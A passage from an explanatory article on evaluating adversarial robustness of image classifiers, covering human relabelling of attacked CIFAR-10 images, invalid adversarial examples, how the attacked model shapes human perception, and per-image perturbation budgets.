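| Network's accuracy, invalid images removed | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy, all images | (7,371 + about 1,675) / 10,000 | 90.46% |

On average, people correctly labelled 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images they were shown, or about 64%. They were not shown the other 7,371 attacked images, but are assumed to label all of them correctly.

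### How firm the 90% estimate is

That assumption makes 90.46% an upper estimate, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. Sharif and colleagues' participants gave the original label to only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If people labelled the unseen images with 95% accuracy, the total would fall to 86.8%, or to 85.3% with 93% accuracy. Because a modest change in the assumption removes the match between human accuracy and the predicted limit for networks, the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

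People would make some of these errors even without the attack. If they scored about 64% on the attacked images and 25 points higher on the clean versions, they mislabelled about 11% of the clean ones. The attack then accounts for about 660 of the 950 errors an average person made, or 6.6% of the whole test set. Some of the 727 invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. The network misclassified 632 test images before any attack, and these are among the 2,629.

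The panel was also small and not independent. Its three members belonged to the group testing the explanation and already knew CIFAR-10. GPT-4 gave the original label to only 44% of the attacked images, so it is a poor substitute for a fourth person. A slightly different prompt raised its accuracy by about 5% in a preliminary test.

Whether an image counts as valid also depends on the size of the panel, because one confident correct answer is enough. Adding people can therefore only reduce the number of invalid images. With a hundred labellers, even a very unclear image would probably receive one such answer. A rule based on the share of people who keep the original label would avoid this dependence on panel size.

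These weaknesses affect the exact figures more than the basic finding. All three people lost more than 20 points, and a conservative rule still left hundreds of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so others can add labels.

### Changes that sway people without changing the label

Smaller changes can influence people without making them change their answer. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment, an attack had pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else.

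With changes of at most 2/255, participants chose the version that the attack had pushed towards the named class 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that was not used to create the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is small, but it appeared in three experiments with almost 400 people each, and it grew as the budget rose to 16/255.

However, people made relatively few errors when asked simply to label single attacked images, even at 16/255. For these attacks and photographs, people therefore still largely give images the same label at a budget of 16/255, even though a budget of 2/255 can be enough to affect them in some way.

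Experiments that ask people to choose between fixed answers need careful interpretation, because participants can sometimes guess from a superficial feature such as colour. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak, and fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues reduced the risk of such guessing by asking about both classes for the same pair of images, and people's choices changed with the question.

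### Why the attacked model matters

People still gave Veerabadran and colleagues' photographs their original labels at 16/255, but no longer did so for many CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Image size may explain part of the difference, since the photographs were 256 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 images are 32. The model under attack also matters. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo isolated its effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) by attacking the same photographs with the same L2 budgets and network design, varying only how the network was trained.

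The experiments used one standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In total, 119 participants saw images for 0.2 seconds each and chose among nine animal classes. At an L2 attack budget of 30, attacks on the standard network barely affected people's answers. Attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 made people choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

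When the attacks also aimed for a particular class at the same budget, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same budget had almost no effect, so the new label came from how the attack arranged the change, not from the amount of change.

This is probably because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore many faint patterns that people also ignore. To fool such a network, an attack has to alter features that still affect its answer, such as edges and body parts, and people rely on many of these too. An attack on a standard network can alter the faint patterns instead. But the effect does not always increase with the training budget, since attacks on the network trained at 10 changed people's answers less than attacks on the one trained at 3.

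An L2 change of 30 to a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is about five times the largest L2 change that the usual ImageNet budget of L∞ 4/255 allows. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues therefore establish that the choice of attacked model affects whether people change their labels, but they do not establish how many labels change at 4/255. The evidence for the conventional CIFAR-10 budget comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' defended network.

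This exposes a flaw in calibrating budgets on standard models, as Xia and colleagues did. The budgets are meant to test defended models, and at the same ε, attacks on those models can produce changes that are more meaningful to people. So even if people gave every attacked image in the Xia search its original label, the result would not carry over to defended models.

An evaluator can check whether a proposed budget preserves labels by attacking several strong defended models at that budget and asking people to label the resulting images. Sharif and colleagues' experiment suggests including attacks that try to make images look different, because attacks designed only to fool a model may miss the worst cases. The evaluator would need to repeat the check as defences improve. Invalid images made up 28% of the failures of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and that share is likely to grow as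 better models stop failing on valid images.

### Removing invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues propose excluding invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. A model is then no longer marked wrong for giving the same label as people, but the exclusion may also discard real failures. If an attack produced an unrecognizable image of a horse, another search might have found a recognizable one that the model also misclassifies.

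The network's accuracy against valid attacks is between 73.71% and 80.98%. The lower figure applies if every one of the 727 images also has a valid adversarial version within the budget. If none does, all 727 count as correct, and accuracy is (7,371 + 727) / 10,000 = 80.98%. Both figures assume that the panel's verdicts are right and that AutoAttack missed no valid attacks on the other images. To narrow the range, an evaluator would have to resume the attack on each of the 727 images and look for a version that people still label correctly.

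Removal is also one-sided, because the panel inspected only images that the network misclassified. People might also give a different label to some of the other 7,371 attacked images, for which the network kept the original label. These would be invariance-based examples, which the benchmark still counts as successes for the network. If there were 300 of them, removing them too would lower the score from 79.49% to 7,071 / 8,973 = 78.8%.

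Comparing models is harder still, because attacks on different models produce different invalid images. Suppose that, on a test set of 10,000 images, model A fails on 3,000, 300 of them invalid, and model B fails on 2,900, 100 of them invalid. B has the higher accuracy before the invalid images are removed (71% to 70%), but A has the higher accuracy afterwards (72.2% to 71.7%), so the ranking depends on how people label a few hundred images. Removing the same images for every model would keep the test set the same, but an image that remains valid under an attack on A may not remain valid under an attack on B.

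Labelling every model's failures would take a lot of work. The defended models charted in *VanillaBench* have 27% to 64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so each fails on 3,600 to 7,300 images. An evaluator could instead label a random sample and use it to estimate the share of invalid images.

### Setting a budget for each image

Sharif and colleagues suggest giving each image its own threshold. Jacobsen and colleagues' results support this, because some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. With a separate budget ε(x) for each image, robust accuracy becomes

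A = Pr( r(x) > ε(x) ),

where r(x) is again the minimum adversarial distance.

Giving each image its own budget can raise or lower a model's score. The grey bird that disappears into the sky at 8/255 might get a budget of 6/255. A model that first fails on this image at 7/255 would then pass, although it would fail at the usual 8/255. A high-contrast truck might get a budget of 20/255. A model that first fails on the truck at 10/255 would then fail, although it would pass at 8/255. Individual budgets also avoid holding every image to the limit that suits the one people stop recognizing first.

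Choosing the budget ε(x) is difficult because it should be smaller than ε*(x), the smallest change that creates a new class, and a search can only give an upper bound on ε*(x). At L∞ 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm failed to change the class of most digits, but hand editing changed the class of nearly all of them. Budgets based on the algorithm alone would therefore have been too large for many digits.

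Their definition of ε*(x) also leaves out changes that make an image impossible to label. That omission matters on CIFAR-10, where 61% of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images were ambiguous. A safe budget must be smaller than the smallest change that stops people from giving an image its original label, whether or not they would give it a new one.

A simple formula is unlikely to supply these values. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. This is because a program could use such a distance to give any image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

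People could supply the values instead, but it would take a lot of work. Three people labelling each of 10,000 images at four budgets would give 120,000 answers, compared with about 15,800 from the three people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The answers would also depend on which model the evaluator attacked to make the images, so an evaluator who later attacked a stronger defence could find that some budgets were too large.

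Individual budgets also don't account for the direction of a change. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A budget small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noise, so a model could fail on that noise without lowering its score.
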